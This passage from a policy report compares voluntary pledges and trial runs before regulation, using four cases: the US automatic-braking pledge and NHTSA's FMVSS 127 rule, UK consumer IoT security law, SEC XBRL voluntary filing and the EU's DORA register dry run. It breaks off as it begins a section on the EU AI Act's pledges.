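| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
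| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| *Companies at 95% or more* | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

Luxury brands led at first, but the price of a company's cars doesn't seem to fully explain how quickly it added AEB. Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover were among the last to finish, while Toyota, which sells mostly ordinary cars, had AEB on 90% of its cars in the second year.

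A company could have a low figure even when its cars had AEB. Jaguar Land Rover reported 0% for 2020, yet Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that helped monitor the pledge, found AEB standard on all of its 2021 models. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) explains that the company had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements. In 2017 every Volvo passenger car had low-speed AEB, but only 68% counted towards the pledge, because some lacked the required collision warning.

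The companies that finished late moved quickly at the end. Stellantis went from 43% to 96% in a year, and General Motors went from 73% to 98%. IIHS president David Harkey said in Consumer Reports' *Two more automakers cross finish line in race to fulfill automatic braking* that the laggards' "final sprint" showed that a rapid rollout was possible. In 2019, when General Motors was at 29%, a regulator could not have told whether it was unable to fit AEB or was waiting. Four years later it was clear that the company had been waiting, at least for a system this basic.

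Honda reached 96% in 2021 but fell back below 95% the next year, to 93%. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) attributes the drop to supply-chain problems.

The 95% target also let companies leave out the vehicles they found hardest to equip. When heavier vehicles were added to the calculation, the target covered all of a company's vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, with no separate target for the heavier ones. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that General Motors already met the overall target that year, although only 6% of its heavier vehicles had AEB. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that Stellantis was the last to meet the target for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, in the year to August 2026.

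### Fewer crashes

IIHS research found that cars with both a collision warning and AEB had about 50% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle in front. A warning alone cut these crashes by nearly a third. IIHS estimated that systems that also detect pedestrians reduce crashes with pedestrians by 25 to 27%.

These figures come from comparing the crash records of cars with and without the systems, not from a randomized experiment. Where AEB was an optional extra, the drivers who paid for it may have been more careful than average, which would make it look more effective than it is. This self-selection, by drivers instead of firms, could explain part of the 50% difference but probably not all of it. IIHS later projected from the 50% figure that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

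A 50% fall in crashes is also weak evidence about deaths. In 2019, police recorded nearly 2.2 million crashes in which cars and light trucks hit vehicles ahead of them, and 1,798 people died in those crashes. Most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, the fastest speed in the pledge's test. About three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, and IIHS said in 2022 that most pedestrian detection systems did not work well in the dark.

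By then most standard systems earned a higher rating than the pledge required, and IIHS dropped the test from its safety awards because it no longer separated good systems from mediocre ones. Near-universal success showed that 20 companies could pass an easy test, but not how much harder a test they could have passed.

### What the rule requires

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the rule, known as FMVSS 127, and the reasons for it.

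| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Slow by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | No contact at up to 50 mph if the driver does not brake, or 62 mph if the driver brakes too weakly |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | No contact in set tests, in daylight and darkness |
| Braking for no reason | Not covered | Two track tests |
| Vehicles covered | 95% of each company's output | Every new vehicle up to 10,000 pounds |

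AEB must also work above the speeds at which NHTSA tests whether it avoids a crash, up to about 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian. Carmakers must comply by September 2029, and small manufacturers a year later.

NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. The cost is low because the agency assumed that carmakers could comply mainly by upgrading software. It first thought software alone would be enough, but after carmakers and others commented on the proposal, it added the cost of a second sensor, a radar, for 5% of vehicles. The estimate therefore assumes that the rest of the fleet will already have the sensors it needs. Carmakers had been fitting such sensors widely during the pledge, so in that respect early compliance did make the rule cheaper.

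Stopping from a higher speed is more than a harder version of the same task. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed:

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

With firm braking of 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 31 metres from 50 mph. To avoid a collision, the system must start braking at least 0.7 seconds before the car would hit the object at 25 mph, and 1.4 seconds before at 50 mph. At the higher speed, the object is four times as far away when braking must start, and harder to identify. The driver also has more time to steer around it, and the car ahead might turn off, so some of the braking would be unnecessary.

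### One passing model and a whole fleet

NHTSA must show that a standard is "practicable", and its evidence included tests of cars from model years 2019 and 2020. Many of these cars repeatedly avoided both the vehicle ahead and a pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in the agency's existing test procedures. These results did not by themselves show that the cars could meet every part of a new standard. In 2022, about 90% of new vehicles had some form of AEB, but only about 65% met the tests for braking behind another vehicle in NHTSA's consumer ratings program. NHTSA did more tests in 2023 and argued that the success of one mass-market model showed that the standard could be met.

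One such model is good evidence that the technology exists and, because the car sells at an ordinary price, that the equipment need not be expensive. Honda's engine was similar evidence in the 1970s, but neither showed whether other companies could do the same by the deadline.

The carmakers replied that passing a test once is different from passing it reliably in every car they sell without causing unnecessary braking. This matters because the law makes a carmaker responsible for every vehicle. Suppose an inspection consists of 50 independent runs, and a car must avoid contact in all of them.

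| Chance of avoiding contact in one run | Chance of avoiding contact in all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A carmaker that wants to be 95% sure of passing needs a system that works 999 times in 1,000. A single pass is much weaker evidence of reliability than that, because a car that avoids contact in only 95% of runs would still pass the whole inspection about one time in 13. A regulator that tested 13 such models could expect to find one that passed. The best result from several models therefore reflects luck as well as reliability, and repeating the tests on more cars of the same model would help to separate the two.

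Cars also differ from one another. Sensors sit at slightly different angles, windscreens get dirty and tyres wear. A heavy pickup takes different engineering from a small saloon. In 1973 the EPA estimated what share of each company's sales would meet emissions standards. A similar estimate for braking would have addressed the carmakers' objections more directly than results from one car model could.

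False braking is harder to test. A system that brakes too readily will do well in avoidance tests but badly on the road, where the car behind may hit it. Suppose a million cars each pass 10,000 harmless objects a year that briefly look like obstacles, such as signs over the road or cars parked on a bend. If the system wrongly brakes for one in a million, there will be 10,000 unnecessary stops a year. Two track tests can catch a system that often brakes for nothing, but only records from cars in everyday use can measure a rate that low. Millions of cars with AEB were already on the road, but the pledge's annual reports counted how many cars had it, not how often it braked wrongly.

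NHTSA accommodated some of these objections. It had proposed that carmakers comply with most of the requirements within three years of the final rule and with the rest within four, but it gave them five years because the technology needed more time to mature. It also allowed carmakers to switch AEB off in modes such as towing, where braking might be unsafe. It kept the requirement to avoid contact, however, and maintained that only regulation could ensure that every car had an effective system. NHTSA had seen adoption of other safety features level off at about 70% of vehicles when they were included in its consumer ratings but not required.

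### The lawsuit and the proposed delay

Several carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the agency granted parts of the requests in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged. The group's president called the decision disastrous and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers, raise prices and do little for safety.

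In January 2025 the group sued in the D.C. Circuit. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025), and objected in particular to the 62 mph requirement. That claim is much stronger than the claim that reliability across a fleet is unproven, and NHTSA's test results count against it. The Trump administration took office three days after the group sued and began to review the rule. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, which the carmakers did not oppose.

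On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline to September 2031. In NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked the public for data on whether the standard is practicable, how often cars brake when nothing is in the way, and how dangerous that is.

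The new results support the carmakers' point about reliability but are weaker evidence about what carmakers could do by 2029. Companies had little reason to sell a fully compliant system four years early, especially while they were suing to overturn the rule and a new administration was reviewing it. The EPA faced the same difficulty in judging carmakers' test cars in 1972. When carmakers have had a reason to improve, they have done so. IIHS introduced a faster test in 2024, with a motorcycle and a semitrailer among the targets, and reported in December 2026 that many current systems perform far above the pledged level.

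Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it confusing that the same department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The comparison is only partly fair, because a self-driving car can carry more expensive sensors than an ordinary family car. The September 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposal.

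## Security of consumer devices in the United Kingdom, 2018 to 2024

When the UK government asked makers of smart doorbells, speakers, toys and other internet-connected products to follow a voluntary security code of 13 guidelines, only three companies publicly pledged to do so. By comparison, twenty carmakers, nearly the whole US market, signed the braking pledge. Parliament then passed a law whose first three requirements came from the code. The government had few early adopters to learn from, so it had to decide what it meant that the other companies had not pledged.

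### Thirteen guidelines

In 2016 the malicious program Mirai took over cameras and routers by trying a list of common factory passwords such as "admin". Its operators used about 100,000 of these devices to flood a company that helps direct internet traffic with requests, and Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) aimed partly to reduce such attacks. IoT stands for the Internet of Things, everyday objects that connect to the internet.

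The first guideline is that makers should stop using the same default password on every device. The second is that they should publish a contact for people who find security flaws and act promptly on their reports. The third is that they should keep software updated and state how long updates will continue. The government put these three first because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term.

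The other ten cover storing passwords and keys securely, encrypting communications, closing unused access points, detecting altered software, protecting personal data, coping with outages, monitoring usage data for signs of attack, letting owners delete their data, making installation easy and checking incoming data for errors.

The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Australia and India drafted codes with the same 13 principles. But according to *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), the impact assessment by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, only three manufacturers had publicly pledged to follow the code, about 1.8% of the 170 the department expected the law to cover.

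### Counting makers that could receive a warning

Pledges were a poor measure of what companies did, because a company could follow a guideline without pledging. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has a better measure. Since 2018 the security firm Copper Horse has taken popular products from retailers' websites around the world and checked whether their makers publish a way to report security flaws. Companies cannot opt out of the sample, because the researchers check this themselves. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) gives the results.

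| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The sample grew from 330 makers in 2019 to 491 in 2025, and the fall in 2023 coincided with a large expansion of the sample. Europe trailed other regions before 2024 but was slightly ahead by 2025, at 47% of makers, against 45% in North America and 35% in Asia.

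The survey does not break the figures down by company size, but its foreword describes smaller and newer companies as lagging far behind. Consistent with this, 24% of the 68 makers that joined the sample in 2025 had a way to report flaws, compared with 43% of the rest. Among makers that sell mainly to businesses, 44 of 48 had one. Business customers may ask about security before they buy, while shoppers usually cannot judge it.

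### Who answers a survey

The government also needed to know what compliance would cost. Its contractor, the consultancy RSM, approached more than 2,000 companies, but only 22 manufacturers and 12 retailers responded. Independent checks from around the same time showed that these companies looked much better than the market as a whole.

| | Manufacturers that answered | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
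| Have a policy for reporting flaws | 12 of 16 | 18.9% of makers |
| State how long updates will last | 4 of 17, for all products | 4 of 253 products |
| Sell no products with default passwords | 16 of 17 | 90% of products |

The product checks came from the consumer group Which?. It counted products rather than companies, so the last two rows are only roughly comparable. The gap is still very large for the first two requirements, and DCMS used the independent figures to estimate how many companies would have to change.

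The government could not correct the cost estimates in the same way. Only four of the 16 manufacturers lacked a reporting policy, so the estimate of the staff time needed to introduce one (28 days a year) is based on very few companies. Almost none gave a cost for removing default passwords, so officials used the average of the other two costs. Self-selection therefore left the government with little evidence from the companies that would have to change most.

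### Why the government stopped waiting

The government said it had always preferred to let the market solve the problem, but by 2021 DCMS had concluded that the market would not, for three reasons. Much of the harm from a hacked device falls on other people, such as the users of a website it helps to attack. Buyers cannot see how secure a product is, and 72% of those who did not rank security among their main concerns assumed it was already built in. Makers gain by getting products to market quickly and cheaply.

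A consultation in 2019 drew 60 responses, many in favour of regulation, and a second in 2020 drew 110. The department then compared a voluntary security label, a compulsory label and a compulsory minimum standard. It expected that only companies that had already pledged would use the voluntary label, so it put that option's net benefit over ten years at £3.7 million. Its central estimate for the minimum standard was £6.8 billion.

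The £6.8 billion figure depends on the assumption that buyers of compliant products would be half as likely to become victims of cybercrime. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, said that no data existed on crime involving these devices specifically. A break-even calculation, which requires fewer assumptions, shows that the law would pay for itself by preventing about 30,000 incidents a year, or 1% of the cybercrime recorded in England and Wales in 2019.

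The UK government's *Secure by Design Consultation Stage Regulatory Impact Assessment*, published for the 2019 consultation, estimated that a compulsory label would cost £1.2 million over ten years. By 2021 the estimate for such a label had risen to £142.5 million, mostly because officials had added the cost of disposing of unsold products that did not comply. For the minimum standard, they expected disposal to cost £96.6 million, about three times as much as improving the products (£30.4 million). The department thought the disposal figure was probably too high, since shops could sell old stock before the deadline. Even so, early adopters could have provided little evidence about this cost, because a company that improves its next model voluntarily can still sell the old one.

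### How three guidelines became law

Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022. The Act and the 2023 regulations that set out the requirements applied from 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Importers and retailers have duties too.

The three requirements come from the code's first three guidelines, but two of them are much narrower than the originals.

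| | Passwords | Reporting flaws | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 code | No universal default | Publish a contact and act promptly on reports | Provide timely, secure updates and say how long they will last |
| 2023 regulations | Unique and hard to guess | Publish a contact and say when people will get a reply | Say how long updates will last, at a minimum |
| Already met, by DCMS's estimate | 90% | 19% | 2% |
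| Estimated yearly cost per maker | £10,918 | £4,559 | £17,277, then £12,958 |
| How an outsider can check | Test the product | Look for the information | Look for the information |

The update rule requires a maker to publish a support period but lets it choose a short one. The rule on reporting flaws requires a maker to tell people who report a flaw when they will hear back, but sets no deadline for fixing it.

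DCMS gave several reasons for leaving out the other ten guidelines. They did not apply to every product, companies would need longer to prepare for them, and the department would have to gather more evidence. Few respondents to the consultation had offered evidence that all 13 would improve security enough to justify the delay. Ministers could also add requirements later without a new Act.

The code's wording shows why some of the ten guidelines would have been awkward to enforce. The one on monitoring applies only to products that collect usage data. Encryption has to suit the device, and according to the code, detailed advice about it can quickly go out of date. Other laws already required companies to protect personal data.

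### The easiest requirements or the most useful

The figures do not fit well with the explanation that the government chose the short list because its requirements were the easiest for companies to meet and for officials to check. Almost no products met the update requirement, and it was expected to cost the most. The password rule is not easy to check either. Anyone can look up a published contact or support period, but the NCSC thought it would be disproportionate to test every product entering the UK.

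The alternative explanation, that the government chose the three requirements because they had the largest benefit, has better support. The government ranked them as the top three in 2018, before it knew how many companies would follow the code. The NCSC later said they would make "the most fundamental difference" to security. It argued that the other measures achieve little if nobody can report a flaw and owners don't know whether their device still gets updates. This was expert judgment, and the department never estimated the benefits of all 13 measures for comparison. Many respondents to the consultations agreed with the choice, but some of them were manufacturers and retailers, who had reason to prefer a short list.

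The government appears to have chosen the subjects of the guidelines for their benefit, but ease of checking seems to have mattered more in deciding what each guideline would require. Providing prompt updates protects owners more than announcing when updates will stop, and the department itself called timely updates one of the most important protections. But a promise to provide good updates is harder to check than a published date. The government appears to have written two of the three requirements so that an official could check them from a desk.

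### The months before the deadline

Between November 2023 and April 2024, contractors for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) tried to survey the manufacturers, and 33 of the 394 they identified took part. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, according to DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024).

Of the 33 manufacturers surveyed, 58% said all their products already had a contact for reporting flaws. When the contractors looked for public evidence from 70 companies, they found it for 24, or about a third. The two methods agreed more closely on passwords, at 52% and 46%. Only 27% of the surveyed manufacturers published a support period for every product.

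None of the 33 said it did not intend to meet a requirement, and for each requirement at least 85% thought they were likely to meet it by the deadline. Manufacturers and trade bodies described the requirements as generally straightforward, except for the support period. A manufacturer that depends on suppliers around the world may not know how long those suppliers will keep fixing their components.

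Companies' other difficulties came from the law. They did not know whether some Bluetooth products were covered or what the compulsory statement of compliance had to look like. They were most concerned about the deadline, because the law applied to products already in warehouses and shops. The voluntary code had no legal boundaries, no paperwork and no deadline, so even a large number of early adopters would not have run into these problems.

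### After April 2024

The best evidence about compliance since then comes from Copper Horse, which counts the makers that publish a contact and give some idea of when they will respond. This is close to what the law requires. The share of makers doing both more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and rose again to 28% in 2025. The sample is worldwide, though, and many of the 72% that fell short may not sell in Britain.

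Results for products on sale in UK shops are more relevant. Among the makers of up to 15 popular products at each of six UK retailers, 86% had a way to report flaws in 2025, up from 73% a year earlier. The figure was 100% at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, and 60% at Amazon UK. Some makers of popular products therefore still had no contact for reporting flaws more than a year after the law took effect. These checks did not cover passwords or support periods.

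The law probably explains only part of the improvement. At US retailers, which it does not cover, the figure rose from 45% to 77%. The law may have contributed to that rise, because a company that writes a policy for British customers can publish it worldwide, but Australia and the EU were also introducing rules, and the researchers had changed how they sampled products. The law's influence is clearer in the policies themselves. Panesar and colleagues found that some new ones mention the UK Act by name, and that companies often put them on the legal pages of their websites instead of where security researchers would normally look.

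### Unable or unmotivated

Most of the companies that ignored the code probably could have followed at least the part about reporting flaws. The cost was modest, and 20 makers in the sample went from having no policy to passing both parts of Copper Horse's test in a single year. Lack of motivation fits this better than lack of ability, although some companies may not have known about the code. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) quotes a Copper Horse representative calling the low figures "pretty damning" whether they reflected "a conscious choice, or purely ignorance". Almost all the manufacturers in the DSIT survey knew about the regulations, but the survey cannot settle the matter because companies that had never heard of them were less likely to answer.

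Cost is a more plausible obstacle for small companies. DCMS estimated that the whole regime would cost each manufacturer about £52,000 in the first year, which is 0.14% of an average manufacturer's turnover but about 1.6% of a small one's. The second figure would be above the 1% threshold at which OSHA looks more closely. About 72% of the manufacturers were small, but DCMS refused to exempt them because one insecure device can expose everything else on a home network.

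Some sellers cannot usefully be classed as unable or unwilling to comply, because nobody can find them. On Walmart's website, the researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and another product whose brand appeared to sell trousers. Neither product had a maker that a researcher could warn or a regulator could easily question, which is one reason to give retailers duties as well.

The voluntary period produced far less evidence about the other ten guidelines. Copper Horse counted only policies for reporting flaws, and the department's compliance figures covered only the three subjects that became law. If ministers decide to make more of the code mandatory, they will know little about how many companies already follow those guidelines or what compliance costs them.

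## Trial filing before compulsory financial reporting in the United States and the European Union

Financial regulators have sometimes let firms practise a task before requiring it, whereas the British ministers had little evidence about most of their security code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted trial filings for four years before it made companies submit their accounts in a new electronic format. EU supervisors held one rehearsal in 2024, before banks and insurers had to submit registers of their technology suppliers.

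### Accounts that software can read

Comparing the accounts of thousands of companies used to require copying the figures into a database by hand or paying a data firm that did so. XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language) attaches a standard tag to each figure, so a program can find every company's revenue or debt. From 2005, the SEC's *XBRL Voluntary Financial Reporting Program on the EDGAR System* let companies attach a tagged copy of their accounts to their normal filings.

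The normal filing remained the official version. Volunteers had limited liability for mistakes in the tagged copy and had to warn investors not to rely on it. According to the SEC's *Interactive Data to Improve Financial Reporting* (2009), the release that made XBRL compulsory, over 100 companies had taken part by then, or about 1% of those the rule would cover. *The role of agency costs in the voluntary adoption of XBRL-based financial reporting* (2020) counts 140 over the whole program.

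Most studies found that the volunteers were large. *Voluntary XBRL Adopters and Firm Characteristics* (Ragothaman, 2012) compared 102 of them with 102 competitors of roughly similar size, and the typical volunteer was still worth about twice as much as the typical competitor. The volunteers were also more profitable on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. About a tenth of them were in business services, an industry that includes companies selling XBRL software.

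The evidence on governance conflicts. Premuroso and Bhattacharya (2008) found that companies were more likely to volunteer early to file in XBRL format if they were well governed, large, or liquid (having enough cash and similar assets to pay short-term debts). But their sample had only 20 early filers. Callaghan and Nehmer, as summarised by Ragothaman, found that 39 volunteers had lower governance ratings than similar companies. For a regulator estimating costs, size mattered more than either governance result, because most of the companies awaiting the rule were small.

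### Cost estimates from 22 companies

To estimate what the rule would cost, the SEC sent questionnaires to 35 volunteers, and 22 answered. Five of the 22 had a business interest in XBRL, for example as filing agents or consultants. The SEC left them out because removing them raised the average cost by 20%.

The other companies had needed about 125 hours to tag their main financial statements the first time and about 17 hours the second time. The SEC valued each hour at $250 and added the cost of software, outside help, tagging the notes to the accounts and posting the data on the company's website.

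| Cost of one filing | Average estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| First filing | $40,510 | $82,220 |
| Later filings in the first year | $13,450 | $21,340 |
| First filing with detailed tags in the notes | $30,700 | $60,150 |
| Later filings with detailed tags in the notes | $21,075 | $37,940 |

The volunteers' experience supported only part of this table. They were not required to tag the notes, and few did, so the SEC had to assume that detailed tagging would take 70 hours the first time and half as long afterwards. It had originally proposed tagging the text of the notes as well as the numbers, which it estimated would take 100 hours. Companies' estimates for that fuller version ranged from less than 100 hours to about 1,000. The list of standard tags had also grown from about 4,000 to about 13,000 since the program began.

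The SEC acknowledged that the 22 companies made up 0.21% of those that filed annual reports. It also acknowledged that more than 88% of the 22 belonged to the largest class of filer, with publicly held shares worth over $700 million, compared with 15% of the companies the rule would cover. The upper bounds allowed for the small sample and for the chance that the volunteers were not typical.

The direction of the error was unclear, because a large company has more staff to spare for learning a new system but also has more complicated accounts. The SEC could not settle this from the volunteers' data, so it turned to Japan, where 1,233 companies had joined a pilot before XBRL became compulsory and 768 had described their experience in a survey. Smaller companies there needed 20 to 30% less time for a first filing than the largest. The very smallest had costs about 25% above those of the group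 with the lowest costs, though still below those of the largest, and a quarter of them filed late the first time, compared with 5% of the largest.

The SEC therefore phased companies in by size. About 500 of the largest had to start in 2009, about 1,000 more in 2010, and the remaining 8,700 or so in 2011. Each company had an extra 30 days for its first tagged filing, and again for its first filing with detailed notes. For two years, it also had some protection from liability for honest mistakes that it corrected promptly.

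### What small companies paid

In December 2014, three years after the smallest companies had to start filing in XBRL, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, surveyed firms that prepare XBRL filings for others. It ran the survey with XBRL US, the non-profit that had developed a list of American tags for the SEC. Of the 1,299 small companies covered, 69% paid $10,000 or less a year, 8% paid more than $25,000, and none paid more than $50,000 (XBRL US, 2014). The institute repeated the survey for 2017. AICPA's *XBRL Cost Study reveals lower than expected filing costs* (2018) gives an average of $5,476 across 1,032 companies, 45% below the 2014 average.

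The closest figure in the SEC's release is its forecast of what an average company would pay software makers and filing agents in the rule's fifth year.

| Yearly payments to outside firms | |
|---|---|
| SEC forecast for the fifth year, all companies | $27,800 |
| Small companies, 2014 survey | $10,000 |
| Small companies, 2017 prices | $5,476 |

Small companies would probably have paid less than average anyway. But cutting the forecast by 30%, the most the Japanese results would justify, still leaves about $19,500, nearly twice what small companies were paying in 2014. The true gap may be wider, because the surveyed fees covered all the work of preparing the filings, while the SEC expected companies to spend another 251 hours of their own staff time each year. However, the surveys left out the time companies spent checking their agents' work, and any company that tagged its own accounts.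 XBRL US has an interest in showing that the format is cheap.

The early data therefore overestimated the cost for small companies, mainly because of the learning effect. Self-selection also affected the estimates. Companies with an interest in XBRL made it look cheaper, which the SEC corrected for, while the volunteers' size and complexity made it look more expensive. Size cannot explain the fall in cost between 2014 and 2017, though, because both surveys covered small companies.

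The volunteer companies' own hours fell by 85% between their first and second filings, but their experience could not show how the market for outside help would develop. The SEC assumed that a company would pay $6,140 for software and agents at every filing. That figure was an average from companies still working out how to comply, several of which had tried more than one method at once. The SEC warned that prices could rise if demand grew faster than supply, and one company reported that a vendor had raised its price by 65% after the SEC proposed the rule. But another provider was already offering a flat fee of $1,995 a report, or about $8,000 for a year's four reports. This price predicted what small companies would pay in 2014 better than the volunteers' average did.

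Bartley and colleagues checked the volunteers' filings and found that errors became less common over time, according to Ragothaman. They concluded that a voluntary period helps uncover unexpected technical problems before many companies have to file.

### The EU's dry run

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to 20 kinds of financial firm, including banks, insurers and payment companies. It aims to keep them running when their computer systems, or their suppliers' systems, fail. Every firm must keep a register of its contracts for IT services and mark those that support critical functions. Supervisors use the registers to identify suppliers that many firms depend on, so they can oversee the most important ones directly.

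In 2024 the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the supervision of banks, insurers and securities markets, held a dry run. Almost 1,000 firms submitted trial registers on a "best effort" basis, according to ESMA (2024), the securities authority. Incident figures in Regulation Tomorrow's *ESAs issue first report on DORA major ICT related incidents* (2026) imply that DORA covers about 19,000 firms, so roughly one in twenty took part.

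The authorities ran 116 data quality checks on the registers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed every check, and half of the rest failed fewer than five.

The pass rate understates the quality of most of the registers. As with the 50 braking runs, small chances of failure add up. A firm with an independent 98% chance of passing each check would pass all 116 only about one time in ten. The authorities gave each firm feedback on its errors and thought firms could produce adequate registers for 2025.

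### The first compulsory round

The results for 2025 were poor, at least in France. *Résilience opérationnelle numérique* (2025), by the French supervisor of banks and insurers, the ACPR, reports that 84% of firms filed a register, but that European systems could process only 39% of those. About a third of the firms that had to file therefore produced a register that could be processed. This figure is not directly comparable with the 6.5% from the dry run, because a register could have some faults and still be processed.

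Many of the failures were small. Some firms gave the filing deadline where the form asked for the date the register described. Others used the wrong text encoding. A register consisted of 15 tables, each in its own file with a name that had to start with a lower-case "b". ACPR (2025) warned that the system would reject the whole register if one file was wrongly named.

Some problems were harder to fix. Registers had to include an international identification code for each supplier, but the law did not require suppliers to have one. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for large banks, pointed out in *DORA Register of Information* (2025) that firms could not control how quickly a supplier got its code. Suppliers outside the EU could not use the alternative European code.

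Regulators caused some of the trouble. After the dry run, they replaced its spreadsheet template with plain data files. Shortly before the real filing, they also announced the end of the software tool that firms had used in the dry run, so firms had to build their own. National authorities then set different formats and deadlines. According to AFME, these changes limited the value of early testing. The ACPR agreed that the checks had still been changing while firms were filing.

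The ACPR also blamed firms for underestimating the work and making little use of its test system, and noted that few had taken part in the dry run. Low participation may well have contributed, but the ACPR did not compare firms that took part with firms that did not. Even if the participants did better, they may have been better organised from the start.

According to its *Webinaire DORA* (2026), the ACPR stabilised its checks and automated its error reports for 2026. French firms also had three months between the date the register described and the filing deadline, up from about two weeks. The 2025 registers were still good enough for one of their main purposes, designating critical technology suppliers. PwC Legal (2026) reports that the authorities used them to designate 19 suppliers, which they named in November 2025.

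### Why a rehearsal is better evidence than a pledge

Almost 1,000 firms submitted trial registers to the European authorities. The rehearsal showed that more than nine in ten of them could not yet comply without a fault, and which of the 116 checks each had failed. If the authorities had asked for pledges instead and the same firms had signed, they would have learned only that those firms expected to comply. Pledges don't show which firms tried and fell short, because a firm that doubts its ability can decline to sign, and one that signs has nothing to report until the deadline.

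The regulator can also act on the pattern of failures before the rule becomes binding. A firm that fails a check nearly everyone else passes probably has a problem, but if most firms fail the same check, the regulator should look first at its own instructions.

Firms that volunteer for a trial filing are self-selected and probably better prepared than the rest, so their success is weak evidence about other firms, as it was for the lime kilns. Their failure is stronger evidence, because if they struggle, the others probably will too. The French results fit this reasoning.

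A trial filing can exaggerate how hard a rule will be to meet, because a firm making its "best effort" may leave gaps that it would fill if it faced a penalty. Checking whether the faults are quick to correct helps to separate careless firms from those in real difficulty, but repeating the trial would help more. The SEC could measure how fast its volunteers learned because they filed more than once, whereas the European authorities held one dry run and then changed the form.

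A trial filing helps a regulator only if the regulator makes changes in response, but every change makes the firms' practice less useful. AFME suggested building on existing templates and tools instead of replacing them, and publishing any changes well before the deadline. A second, shorter trial of the final version would also have caught errors such as wrongly named files.

Firms also learn only about the part of a rule that they rehearse. The XBRL volunteers did not have to tag their notes, which the SEC expected to take more work than the main statements once companies had some practice. DORA's dry run tested whether firms could list their contracts, but the law also sets rules for what those contracts must contain. When DORA took effect, only 4% of the French banks that answered an ACPR questionnaire rated themselves fully compliant on managing supplier risks, and ACPR put the figure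 for the end of 2025 at only 25%. The banks most often reported difficulty negotiating with suppliers, which no trial register could have tested.

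## The EU AI Act: the AI Pact and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

For the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, the EU relied mostly on companies' promises, whereas the financial supervisors who rehearsed DORA could count participants' mistakes. Through the AI Pact, the EU invited companies to prepare before most of the Act's duties applied. The later Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they meet duties already in force. These models can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT.

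The Act became law on 1 August 2024, but its duties arrive in stages. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 amendments, gives these dates:

| | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to train staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
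| Commission can enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Three pledges

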